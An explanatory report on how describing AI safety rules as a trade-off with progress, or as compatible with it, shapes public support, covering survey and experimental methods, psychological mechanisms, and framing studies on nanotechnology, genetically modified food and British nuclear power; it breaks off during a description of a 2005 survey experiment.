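# How framing AI risk as a trade-off with progress shapes public support for safety policy

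## What are trade-off and complementarity frames, and how are their effects measured?

Governments can oversee artificial intelligence by requiring tests before a company releases a model, sending in outside auditors, demanding reports of accidents, or limiting how fast the most powerful systems improve. Critics of such oversight often say that it holds back progress, by which they may mean innovation, economic growth, new medicines or a national lead in technology. Others say that a country can have both safety and progress. Survey researchers want to know whether describing the rules in one way rather than the other changes how many people support them.

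A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasizes some considerations and leaves out others. A trade-off frame presents safety and progress as competing, so that more of one means less of the other. A complementarity frame presents the two as compatible, or presents safety as helping progress. The framing effect is the difference in opinion that the description causes. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to receive different descriptions and comparing their opinions.

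### Equivalence and emphasis

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. One is equivalence framing, in which the wording changes but the facts stay the same. Suppose one group reads that an AI system passed 95% of its safety tests, and another reads that it failed 5%. Both groups have the same information, so if the second group is more worried, the wording caused the difference.

In emphasis framing, each group reads about a different consideration. One group reads that a testing law would catch dangerous flaws before the public encounters them. Another reads that the same law would delay useful products. Both statements can be true, and a person who likes the law less after reading about delay has made no logical error, because they are considering a different effect of the law.

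Most frames in arguments about science are emphasis frames. *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, by the communication scholars Nisbet and Scheufele, lists the recurring ones, including social progress, economic competitiveness, "runaway science" that calls for precaution, public accountability, and a "third way" between opposed camps. A trade-off frame for AI typically sets social progress or economic competitiveness against the fear of runaway science. A complementarity frame is close to the third way.

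A trade-off frame stresses a consideration, but it also contains a factual claim, that safety slows progress, which may be false. A two-year licensing process would probably delay new AI products, but a two-day check might not. Support could therefore fall after a trade-off message for at least two reasons. Listeners may have learned, or wrongly concluded, that the rule slows progress more than they had thought. Or they may have already believed this, and the message led them to give it more weight. Political scientists often call the first effect persuasion and reserve "framing" for the second. An experimenter can begin to separate the two by also asking respondents how much they expect the rule to slow AI down, though few political messages have only one of these effects.

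Complementarity frames also include a factual claim. The weak version is only that a country can have both safety and progress. The strong version is that safety produces progress, for instance because people adopt technology they trust. Someone could accept the weak version and still reject the strong one.

### Both frames in AI politics

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used the weak version of the complementarity frame at the American embassy in London on November 1, 2023, the day before she joined an international summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that she and President Biden rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation: "We can and we must do both." She asked for legislation that would strengthen safety "without stifling innovation", and warned that without regulation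 and strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. She didn't argue that safety rules would speed up innovation. She had made the same point in July to consumer, labor and civil rights leaders, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023).

Her successor, JD Vance, chose the opposite description. At a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The Washington Times (2025) also quoted him as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that building would. Progress in this speech meant jobs, health care, economic innovation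 and national security.

The word "excessive" matters because nearly everyone opposes excessive regulation, but people disagree about which rules are excessive. Vance also said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a favorable opinion piece. A survey message that said only "regulation kills innovation" would be cruder than the speech because it would omit both qualifications.

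In the autumn of 2026 it became harder to match each side of the debate to a single frame. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), combined both frames. It used a trade-off frame for the pace of technical advance, accepting a slowdown but promising that "progress will still seem fast". It used a complementarity frame for national lead, arguing that coordinated pacing could allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". By November the emphasis had moved somewhat toward the trade-off. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that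 faster development had made "the central tradeoffs more acute", while still calling a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

President Trump objected at once, mostly citing competition with China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on September 13. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he allowed that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said won't happen. The next day he wrote that regulation could drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports. This factual claim is explicit, and it is a strong one given that the heads of several of those companies were asking for the slowdown.

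On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives in Washington, promised that he would "never stifle" the growth of AI, and said that the race with China had no "second place". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that he also announced a voluntary accord that day, under which companies would accept internal and external reviews, and praised their "self-policing". He therefore set growth against government limits, but not against all safety work. Altman told a television interviewer that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. Other executives, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, had played down the danger of runaway AI.

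Each of these statements combines a frame with other content. A voter who hears Trump on AI hears the trade-off from a party leader, along with a mention of a foreign rival, an insult to the other side and a claim about bankruptcy. If the voter's opinion then changes, any of these could be the cause. Researchers therefore write plainer messages of their own, or vary a few words in a question, to isolate the effect of one element, although this makes the test less realistic.

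### Four ways to measure

A forced-choice poll makes respondents pick one of two positions, without the option of choosing both. An invented example is "Should the government make sure AI is safe, even if it develops more slowly, or let AI develop quickly, even if there is more risk?" The answers show which goal people put first if they can't have both, which is useful to know because legislators sometimes do face that choice. They can't show whether people believe the goals conflict. Harris, for example, could not have expressed her stated view in answering this question. A forced-choice poll taken alone also can't measure a framing effect, because every respondent hears the same trade-off and there is no other framing to compare it with.

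Pollsters can instead ask about each goal separately. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, did so in September 2026, and Labow (2026) summarized the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Respondents rated how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control, promote innovation, and compete with other countries, among other goals. This format lets people reject the trade-off by rating every goal highly, but it doesn't show which goal they would give up if they had to choose.

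A **trade-off clause** is a phrase in a survey question that names a downside of a policy, as in "Do you support mandatory safety testing of AI models, *even if it slows innovation*?" To measure the clause's effect, researchers randomly assign half the sample to get the question with the clause and half to get it without, then compare support between the two halves. Without this random split, the poll shows only how many people support testing given that downside.

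Even in a well-controlled comparison, a difference in support between the two wordings doesn't show that the frame changed anyone's mind. A person can consistently support testing when no downside is mentioned and oppose it if it slows innovation, because those are two different questions. The phrase "slows innovation" is also vague, since it could mean a delay of a week or a decade, and each respondent has to assume a length.

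In a **randomized message experiment**, the researcher randomly assigns some people to read a short text, such as an argument that safety rules will delay medical advances. A control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question about oversight. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only in the message, apart from chance differences, so the gap in their answers estimates the message's effect. Of the four tools, this one comes closest to testing whether political talk changes views.

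A framing experiment tests one text, which participants read with more attention than most people give to politics, and usually measures its effect only minutes later. If the text mentions both China and medicine, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Participants may also have encountered the argument many times before the study, which researchers call pretreatment. In that case, the experiment measures only the effect of one more exposure.

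The control group matters most when a study compares two frames. If support for oversight were 54% after a trade-off message and 62% after a complementarity message, researchers would need a third group that saw neither message to tell whether the first lowered support or the second raised it.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare policies whose features vary at random. Each person might choose between two AI laws that differ in who does the testing, how many dangerous failures the tests would prevent and how long they would delay new products. After several rounds with many people, the researcher can work out how much each feature affects the choice. If respondents pick laws with no delay 56% of the time and laws with a two-year delay 42% of the time, the two-year delay lowers a law's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points.

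The great advantage of this kind of conjoint experiment is that it specifies the size of each law's downside, so researchers can estimate how much extra safety would make up for a two-year delay. They can't estimate this from a vague phrase like "even if it slows innovation". But because respondents must choose one of two laws, the average law wins exactly half its contests whether the public likes such laws or detests them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a majority supports any of the laws, unless the researcher asks that separately. It also tells respondents what each law's downside is, so it measures how they weigh a downside they take as given, not whether a politician could convince them that it exists.

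### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher recruits 2,000 people and assigns them by chance to two groups of 1,000. The control group reads nothing, and 60% of it supports mandatory testing of AI models. The other group first reads a trade-off message, and 54% of it supports testing. The estimated framing effect is

54% − 60% = −6 percentage points.

Another draw of 2,000 people would give a slightly different number. For two separate groups, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

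1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. The effect is thus −6 ± 4.3, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 10 points to a drop of less than 2. Zero lies outside that range, so the message probably did lower support. How much it did so is still quite uncertain.

The margin of error for each group alone is only about 3 points. Readers who know that figure from news reports tend to apply it to the difference between groups, which has a larger margin. Real surveys are often less precise than the simple formula suggests. The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 respondents had a stated margin of 2.9 points, whereas the formula gives 2.1. Pollsters widen the margin mainly because they weight some respondents more heavily than others to match the population. If the invented experiment's margin widened by the same proportion, it would be about 5.9 points,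 and the interval around an effect of −6 would barely exclude zero. Small effects require large samples. Even by the simple formula, the researcher would need about 4,700 people in each group to estimate the difference to within 2 points.

The −6 is an average, so it could mean that 6% of people turned against testing and nobody else changed their mind, or that 16% turned against it while 10% began to support it. A majority still favors testing despite the drop. We can't infer which side has more support from whether a frame changes opinion, or vice versa.

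Now suppose that the same two numbers come from two polling firms. One finds 60% support for testing, and the other, whose question mentions slower innovation, finds 54%. The 6-point gap may not be a framing effect, because respondents were not randomly assigned to the polls and the firms probably differ in much more than one phrase. One may interview all adults and the other only registered voters. One may draw its panel at random from the population, as AP-NORC does, while the other relies on volunteers. An "unsure" option can lower both support and opposition by several points, and so can the preceding questions. The polls may also have been taken at different times. AP-NORC interviewed people from September 24 to 28, 2026, after Amodei's call and Trump's reply, so a poll from August would have reached a public that had heard neither. Any of these differences could produce a gap of 6 points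 or hide a real one. To isolate the effect of the phrase, a single firm has to include both versions in the same survey and randomly assign each respondent to one of them.

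## Why would mentioning a cost to progress change support for safety rules?

A phrase such as "even if it slows innovation" could change people's answers for several reasons. It may lead them to think harder about progress, or change how dangerous AI seems to them. It may present progress as something they are about to lose. It may also offend them by implying that safety can be traded for progress. Psychologists and political scientists developed these explanations by studying other subjects, including nuclear power, food preservatives and the sale of human organs, so applying them to AI requires some inference.

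### Weights and beliefs

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman treat an attitude as a weighted sum. A person evaluates a policy on several considerations and gives each evaluation a weight, according to how much it matters to them at that moment:

attitude = Σ (weight × evaluation), where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is asked about mandatory testing of AI models. She rates the rule +4 on safety and −3 on progress, because she expects it to slow AI down. Safety matters more to her, so the weights are 0.7 and 0.3:

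0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−3) = 1.9

She favors the rule. Then she reads a trade-off message about delay, which brings progress to mind, and she now weighs the two equally:

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5

Most of her support has gone, although she expects the same delay as before. Druckman (2001) gives a well-known example of this kind of effect, in which people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear it described as a matter of free speech or public safety.

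A change of belief works differently. Suppose she reads a complementarity message instead, and it convinces her that testing helps progress a little, because people buy products they trust. Her −3 becomes +1. The message was also about progress, so assume that it too evens out the weights:

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

That is better than the 1.9 she started with, but if she had changed her belief and kept her old weights, she would have reached 3.1. Talking about progress changed her weights, which lowered the rule's score by 0.6 points even though the talk was favorable.

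A complementarity message can therefore backfire. If she thinks more about progress after reading it but doesn't believe it, she ends at 0.5, the same as after the trade-off message. In the weak version of the frame, Kamala Harris's claim that a country can have both safety and progress, she has to believe only that the rule does progress no harm. Her score for the rule's effect on progress then goes from −3 to 0, and her total is 2.0, hardly more than she began with. A study without a control group would show only that this message beat the trade-off message by 1.5 points, which would make it look far more persuasive than it is.

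A pure weighting effect equals the shift in weight times the difference between the two evaluations, here 0.2 × (−3 − 4) = −1.4. Someone who weighed safety and progress equally before the study won't shift any further, so pretreatment can hide an effect.

The progress evaluation can also be positive or negative, depending on the person. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Someone who wants AI to slow down would see a rule's slowing effect as a reason to support it. If learning about that effect moves their progress evaluation from 0 to +3 and leaves the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, their attitude rises from 2.8 to 3.7.

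Survey questions that offer only "support" and "oppose" can also miss weakening support, because they record a change only when someone switches sides. The woman in the example would say she supports testing at both 1.9 and 0.5, because both totals are above zero. She would switch to opposition only if the weight she put on progress passed 4/7, or about 0.57.

The model's weakness is that some combination of weights and beliefs will fit almost any result after the fact, unless researchers also ask people about both. They can't observe the weights directly.

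### The affect heuristic

People's judgments of risk and benefit seem to be linked, whereas the formula treats the evaluations of safety and progress as separate, so that a message about one doesn't change the other. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who judge a technology high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa, and that both judgments are correlated with their overall opinion of it. This is odd because societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless, so among the technologies still in use, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together.

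Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something from a general feeling of liking or disliking it, which psychologists call affect. If so, people should rely on that feeling more when they have little time to think. The researchers had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, and gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. Within each student's ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction, but its statistical significance was borderline.

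Their other experiment is more relevant to political messages because it varied what people read. A little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each group's texts covered only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits. The high-benefit text on nuclear power could almost come from a speech about AI. It described a nearly unlimited supply and a great contribution to the nation's economic development and prosperity.

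In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average rating of the quality the text left out, either risk or benefit, moved as the researchers predicted. Among students who read that nuclear power was low in risk, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text hadn't discussed benefits.

Individual students followed the predicted pattern much less consistently than the averages did. Only half of the 657 attempts to change a rating with a text moved the targeted rating in the intended direction. In 45% of those successes, the other rating then moved the opposite way, as predicted, so the full pattern occurred in fewer than one in four attempts.

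Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment online with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. News of high benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points on the 10-point scale. News of high risks had a larger effect, lowering perceived benefit by 1.01 points, and news of low risks raised it by 0.74. News of low benefits did not raise perceived risk. The average effect is modest and depends on what the news is about. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment showed that feelings produce it, and that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

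A politician who attacks an AI safety rule usually describes the benefits AI would bring if the government left it alone. The more attractive those benefits sound, the less dangerous AI may seem, and the less harm the rule may seem to prevent. In the invented example, the woman's +4 for safety would fall as well. If it fell to +3 and she weighed safety and progress equally, her total would be zero.

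The heuristic could also increase support for the rule. A trade-off message implies that AI poses some danger. A listener who mainly remembers the danger may see less benefit in AI and so mind the delay less, and the replication found that information about risk had the stronger effect. Neither experiment shows which effect is stronger when one text describes both risks and benefits. Efendic and colleagues did give 192 people both kinds of information, but they left that group out of the analysis because it couldn't test the inverse relationship.

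The low-risk text on nuclear power said that risks had been low partly because of heavy federal monitoring, with regulators on site at every plant. Students who read it then rated nuclear power safer and more beneficial, which is roughly what we would expect if oversight builds trust, as complementarity frames suggest. But the text also praised the plants' construction and said that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health, so the ratings can't be attributed to regulation alone. The students rated nuclear power itself rather than its regulation, and people who feel sure that a technology is under control might well see less need for another rule.

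### Loss aversion

People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, often the status quo, and anything below that point feels like a loss.

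The same person can oppose both adopting a safety rule and repealing it once it exists, because they judge gains and losses using the status quo as their reference point. To see how, we can leave the weights aside, keep the value of safety at 4 and of progress at 3, and assume that losses count double (another invented number). If the country has no testing rule, adopting one gains 4 in safety and loses 3 in progress, which feels like 6. The total is −2, so the person opposes the rule. If the rule already exists, repealing it gains 3 in progress and loses 4 in safety, which feels like 8. The total is −5, so the person opposes repeal.

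A speaker can try to choose the audience's reference point. Saying "This rule would slow innovation" treats fast innovation as something the country already has, as JD Vance did more vividly in Paris when he warned about killing an industry. Saying "Dropping the tests would give up a protection" instead presents safety as the thing at risk. Loss aversion can therefore lower or raise support for a rule, depending on whether progress or safety appears as the loss. It also suggests that some kinds of progress make stronger arguments against safety rules than others. People can already have a job or a technological lead, whereas an undiscovered cure is only a forgone gain unless patients have begun to count on it.

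*Framing Theory*, an overview of framing research, traces the idea of equivalence framing to Kahneman and Tversky's "Asian disease" problem, the experiment people cite most often here. Respondents choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the certain program when they read about lives saved, but most prefer the gamble when they read about the same outcomes as deaths.

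This is good evidence that reference points matter, but it measures people's willingness to gamble, not how much more a loss hurts than a gain pleases. It also doesn't closely resemble political talk about AI, because the two versions of the disease problem contain the same facts, while "even if it slows innovation" adds a fact. A faithful AI version would describe the same rule to two groups, telling one that eight of ten expected new drugs would still arrive on time and the other that two of the ten would arrive late.

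### Taboo trade-offs

Everything so far assumes that people are willing to weigh safety against progress when asked. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argued that people find some comparisons offensive in themselves. Parents who are asked what their child is worth in dollars find the question hard to answer, but they also feel that a good parent wouldn't try. In the article's words, "to compare is to destroy". A taboo trade-off is an explicit comparison or exchange that violates such intuitions about a relationship and the values that go with it.

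The theory behind this divides social life into four kinds of relationship: sharing within a community, ranking by authority, exchanging like for like, and dealing at market prices. People readily make trades within one kind but take offense when someone applies the rules of another. A son who asked his mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner would insult her, though the same question is normal in a restaurant. People usually react worst when someone puts a market price on something communal. They mind less when someone treats a market good as communal, and may even find it nice.

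Fiske and Tetlock had mostly theory and pilot data. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) followed with experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Two of these presented people with trade-offs that put a price on sacred values, which a community treats as beyond comparison with ordinary ones. People responded with moral outrage and with "cleansing", an attempt to reaffirm the threatened value. Such reactions can be widespread. In research described in the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*, about 90% of the people surveyed opposed markets in human organs and in adoptions.

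If enough people feel this way about safety from AI, a trade-off frame could raise support for oversight. A company that complains that tests will cost it billions is weighing money against lives, and listeners who find this repellent may back the tests more firmly. The frame might also leave their stated support unchanged. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* attributes the appeal of sacred values to the fact that they remove the need to make trade-offs, and gives the example of people who don't drink, who never have to ask whether they have had enough. Someone who already wants AI tested whatever it costs can't express more support for testing, but may become readier to act. *The Cost of Conviction*, the abstract of a conference talk, reports studies in which sacred-value frames made people less willing to compromise, more prone to outrage and more willing to act.

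None of these experiments tested whether many people treat AI safety as sacred. The closest technological example is in *What's bad is easy*, which discusses what psychologists call protected values. These resist trade-offs much as sacred values do. It describes a rule against eating any genetically modified food, regardless of the food, its cost or which genes were modified. Some people may feel this way about advanced AI. Others who say that safety is very important would probably give some of it up for enough in return.

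The taboo also depends on what "progress" means. Suppose a testing rule would delay an AI-designed drug by a year, and patients would die waiting for it. The choice is then between lives that the tests protect and lives that the drug would save. Psychologists call a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off, and people find it painful but not shameful to consider. Tetlock (2003) reports that people who respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage often go along with them once someone redescribes the choice as tragic or routine. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues something similar about weapons taboos in war, which can stop constraining a decision-maker when they conflict with another norm.

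An opponent of oversight therefore has good reason to talk about patients instead of profits, even when the rule and the delay are the same. Supporters have reason to avoid discussing the trade-off. Fiske and Tetlock expected officials who face taboo trade-offs to obscure them, postpone them or pass them to somebody else, because reasoning openly about them is probably the least effective political strategy. A politician who rejects the comparison as a "false choice", as Harris did, doesn't have to say how much safety is worth. Harris may also have been right that the choice is false, but politicians have this incentive whether or not it is.

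The format of a survey question may also matter. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged both available choices together, the total amount of harm influenced their judgments. If this carries over to AI policy, outrage should affect answers about a single rule with a trade-off clause more than answers to a forced choice between two options shown side by side.

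### Where the predictions conflict

Two invented trade-off clauses could be attached to the same question about mandatory testing: "even if it costs AI companies billions of dollars" and "even if it delays new cancer drugs". Compared with no clause, support should move roughly as follows.

| Mechanism | "costs AI companies billions" | "delays new cancer drugs" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Small fall, if respondents care little about company profits | Larger fall |
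| Affect heuristic | Little change, since the clause gives no reason to like AI | Fall, because AI sounds beneficial and so less risky |
| Loss aversion | Small fall, since the loss is someone else's | Fall, if respondents already count on the drugs |
| Taboo trade-off | Rise, among people who hold safety sacred | No rise, and perhaps a fall |

The mechanisms lead to conflicting predictions about whether the clause about companies would raise or lower support. The predictions are more consistent that the clause about drugs would lower it, though support could still rise among respondents who want AI to slow down or whom the question mostly reminds of danger. None of these theories predicts how many people will respond in each way, and opposite reactions could cancel out in the average.

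Reasoning can't settle whether mentioning the trade-off raises or lowers support, so researchers have to measure the effect for each kind of progress and each wording. A fall in support wouldn't reveal its cause, because weighting, the affect heuristic and loss aversion can all produce one. To tell them apart, an experimenter would also have to ask people how risky AI seems, what they feel they would be losing, and whether the question offended them.

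## What did framing experiments on nanotechnology, genetically modified food and nuclear power find?

Nanotechnology, genetically modified food and nuclear power each set off an argument much like the one over AI, about whether the benefits a country would lose by holding back outweighed the dangers of going ahead. When researchers tested these arguments on the public, most of the effects were small, and some messages moved different people in opposite directions. The British studies of nuclear power are the most useful for thinking about AI, because researchers asked people to accept something they disliked in order to avoid something worse.

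### Specific claims and supporting evidence

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Few Americans knew much about it in 2004, so pretreatment, or exposure to the arguments before the experiment, was hardly a concern. In *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, Cobb (2005) varied how interviewers in a national telephone survey described the technology. NISE Net, a network for public education about nanotechnology, reports a sample of 1,536 adults.

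The frames had consistent effects, though Cobb describes the changes in opinion as not especially large. Frames about particular risks and benefits had larger effects than frames about whether science is good in general. If the same holds for AI, saying that a testing rule would delay new cancer drugs should change more people's opinions than saying it would slow innovation. A poll question that mentions only "innovation" may therefore understate how much a well-made campaign could change opinion.

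Adding evidence to a specific claim made little difference to its effect. James Druckman and Toby Bolsen showed this in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011), using experiments on genetically modified food and on carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in solar cells. Some participants read only an argument, for instance that the most important thing about nanotubes was their effect on the cost and availability of energy. Others read the same argument plus a research finding that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells. The argument against nanotubes was about unknown effects on human health, and the finding paired with it was that mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes reacted as they do to asbestos.

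Arguments that included a finding had barely more effect on support for the technology than arguments that didn't. Factual information also had no greater influence than background factors such as people's values.

Adding a finding to a bare argument may have little effect for two reasons. Someone who has never heard of nanotubes and reads that they matter for energy will probably assume that they help, since there would be little reason to mention them otherwise. A finding that they help then only confirms what the reader already believes. A reader without technical knowledge also can't tell whether doubling the efficiency of a solar cell is a breakthrough or a routine improvement, so the number is unlikely to sway them much. Both explanations are inferences, and they apply best to people who know almost nothing about the subject. An AI engineer who reads that testing takes two days, not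 two years, might well change their mind about a testing rule.

Druckman and Bolsen also gave participants new information in a later survey. People who had already formed a clear opinion rated facts that supported it as more convincing than facts that opposed it, and they tended to read neutral facts as supporting it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It gives the first argument a person hears an advantage, because that argument affects how they judge later evidence.

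### When the same information divides people

Polls in the early 2000s found that the few Americans who said they knew a lot about nanotechnology were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators concluded that support would grow as the public learned more, an idea researchers called the familiarity hypothesis. The polls couldn't establish this, because people who read about new technologies for pleasure probably liked technology to begin with.

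In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave balanced information about risks and benefits to members of a sample of 1,862 Americans and compared them with people who had not received it. The information divided people by their values and did not make them more favorable overall. People with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to prize free enterprise and established authority, became more favorable. People with egalitarian and communitarian values, who tend to worry about inequality and want society to take collective responsibility, became more concerned about the risks. A research brief from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (2009) describes this study and two related ones.

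Kahan calls this process cultural cognition, in which people fit their beliefs about danger to the values of the groups they belong to. Someone who admires business has a reason to doubt that a new industry is dangerous, since the danger would justify restricting it, while someone who distrusts business has a reason to believe that it is. When both read a paragraph on risks and a paragraph on benefits, each finds information that supports the view that fits their values.

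If information moves political groups in opposite directions, the shifts can cancel out in an average. A researcher who looked only at overall support might then report that the information had no effect, even though it had divided people along political lines on a subject where they had not been divided before.

Don Braman, one of Kahan's coauthors, said in the announcement by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies that nothing in the findings suggested polarization over nanotechnology was inevitable. He said much would depend on how people learned about it, "from whom, and with what message".

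In a later survey by Cobb, on using nanotechnology in medicine and to enhance the human body, the effect of discussing risks depended instead on whether people had already heard of nanotechnology. According to NC State, Cobb's university, information about both risks and benefits increased support among those who had. Among those who hadn't, discussing risks reduced support slightly. Perhaps the first group had already assumed that there were risks and took a frank account of them as a sign of honesty. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as education. Since most people have heard of AI, the first group is probably the better guide to how they would respond, and its reaction should make campaigners less sure that mentioning a downside always reduces support.

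### Reluctant acceptance of nuclear power

In the early 2000s the British government and some of its scientific advisers began to describe nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. Karen Bickerstaff and colleagues explored this idea with four focus groups that each met on two evenings, and published their work in 2008. Participants discussed climate change, then radioactive waste, and only at the end whether they would accept one to avoid the other.

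The groups became less hostile to nuclear power and more ambivalent about it. Few participants wholeheartedly supported new power stations, but more decided, usually after some debate, that there was little choice and that nuclear power was the lesser of two evils. Bickerstaff and colleagues called this conditional support "reluctant acceptance". Many participants also resisted the way the researchers had posed the problem.

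*Public Perceptions of Nuclear Power, Climate Change and Energy Options in Britain* (Poortinga, Pidgeon and Lorenzoni, 2006) reports a national survey in which the polling company MORI interviewed 1,491 people in their homes in October and November 2005. Overall, 26% supported nuclear power, 37% opposed it and 32% were unsure. Yet 54% agreed that they were "willing to accept" new nuclear power stations if these would help to tackle climate change. On its own, the 54% overstates the public's enthusiasm for nuclear power, which is better reflected in the title of the team's journal article on the survey, *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!* (Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga, 2008).

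The survey doesn't show that the climate argument doubled support, from 26% to 54%. The same people answered both questions, so there was no control group, and the questions differed in at least three other ways. The second question was about accepting nuclear power, which is a weaker commitment than supporting it. The first question included "not sure" as a full answer, while the second measured how far people agreed with a statement, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements. In the second question, people also had to assume that nuclear power would help prevent climate change, although only 37% of the sample believed it could.

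The other conditions in the survey are a further reason for doubt. Poortinga, Pidgeon and colleagues (2014), in *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power and Climate Change in Britain*, repeated several of the questions with 961 people in March 2013:

| Statement | Agreed in 2005 | Agreed in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, I support nuclear power | 26% | 32% |
| I would accept new stations if they helped to tackle climate change | 54% | 47% |
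| I would accept new stations if they helped to improve energy security | not asked | 52% |
| I would support new stations if we had safer ones | 53% | 55% |

About half of the public agreed whatever the condition, including the one about climate change. Much of the gap between 26% and 54% may come from the conditional form of the question, in which respondents assume they will get something they want before they say whether they agree.

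The 54% is still meaningful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man rates a Britain powered by renewable energy at 8, a Britain that relies partly on nuclear power at 4, and unchecked climate change at 1. If asked whether he supports nuclear power, he compares it with renewables and says no. If asked whether he would accept it to tackle climate change, he compares it with unchecked climate change and says yes. His views are the same both times, but the second question leaves out his favorite option.

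The survey suggests that many people were in his position. If renewable and nuclear energy cost the same, 77% would have preferred renewables and 8% nuclear power. When respondents could name up to three of the best ways to tackle climate change, only 14% included more nuclear power. 74% agreed that Britain shouldn't think of nuclear power as a solution before exploring all other options. Ipsos' *Attitudes Towards Nuclear Energy And Climate Change* quotes Pidgeon as saying that many people who accepted new nuclear power did so only if the country also developed renewables and other strategies.

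The wording of the question also affected which people were in favor. Corner, Venables and colleagues (2011), in *Nuclear power, climate change and energy security*, used a second national survey, of 1,822 people in early 2010. In general, people who worried more about climate change and energy security were less likely to favor nuclear power. But when respondents could express both dislike of nuclear power and conditional support for it in the same answer, people who worried more were more likely to support it. The reversal makes sense if worried people tended to be environmentalists, who liked nuclear power less than others did but had more reason to fear the alternative.

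Support for a technology as a response to a threat depends on people continuing to believe in the threat. Between 2005 and 2013, general support for nuclear power in Britain rose by 6 points, despite the 2011 Fukushima accident, but acceptance of it as a response to climate change fell by 7. Over the same period, the share of Britons who thought the climate was changing fell from 91% to 72%. Poortinga and colleagues suggest that growing doubt about climate change may explain the fall in conditional acceptance just as well as a change in attitudes to nuclear power would. Few of the people who stopped agreeing seem to have become opponents, since opposition stayed fairly stable and "don't know" answers rose by 6 points.

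### Did the climate argument itself change anyone's mind?

An experiment in the 2005 survey comes closer to an answer. Before the last set of questions, interviewers read a short text to 812 respondents and no text to the other 679. The text gave one argument for new nuclear power stations (they emit no carbon dioxide when generating electricity) and one against (Britain could cut emissions by saving energy and developing renewables). Interviewers read it to the first, third and fifth person at each location, which is close to, but not quite, random assignment.

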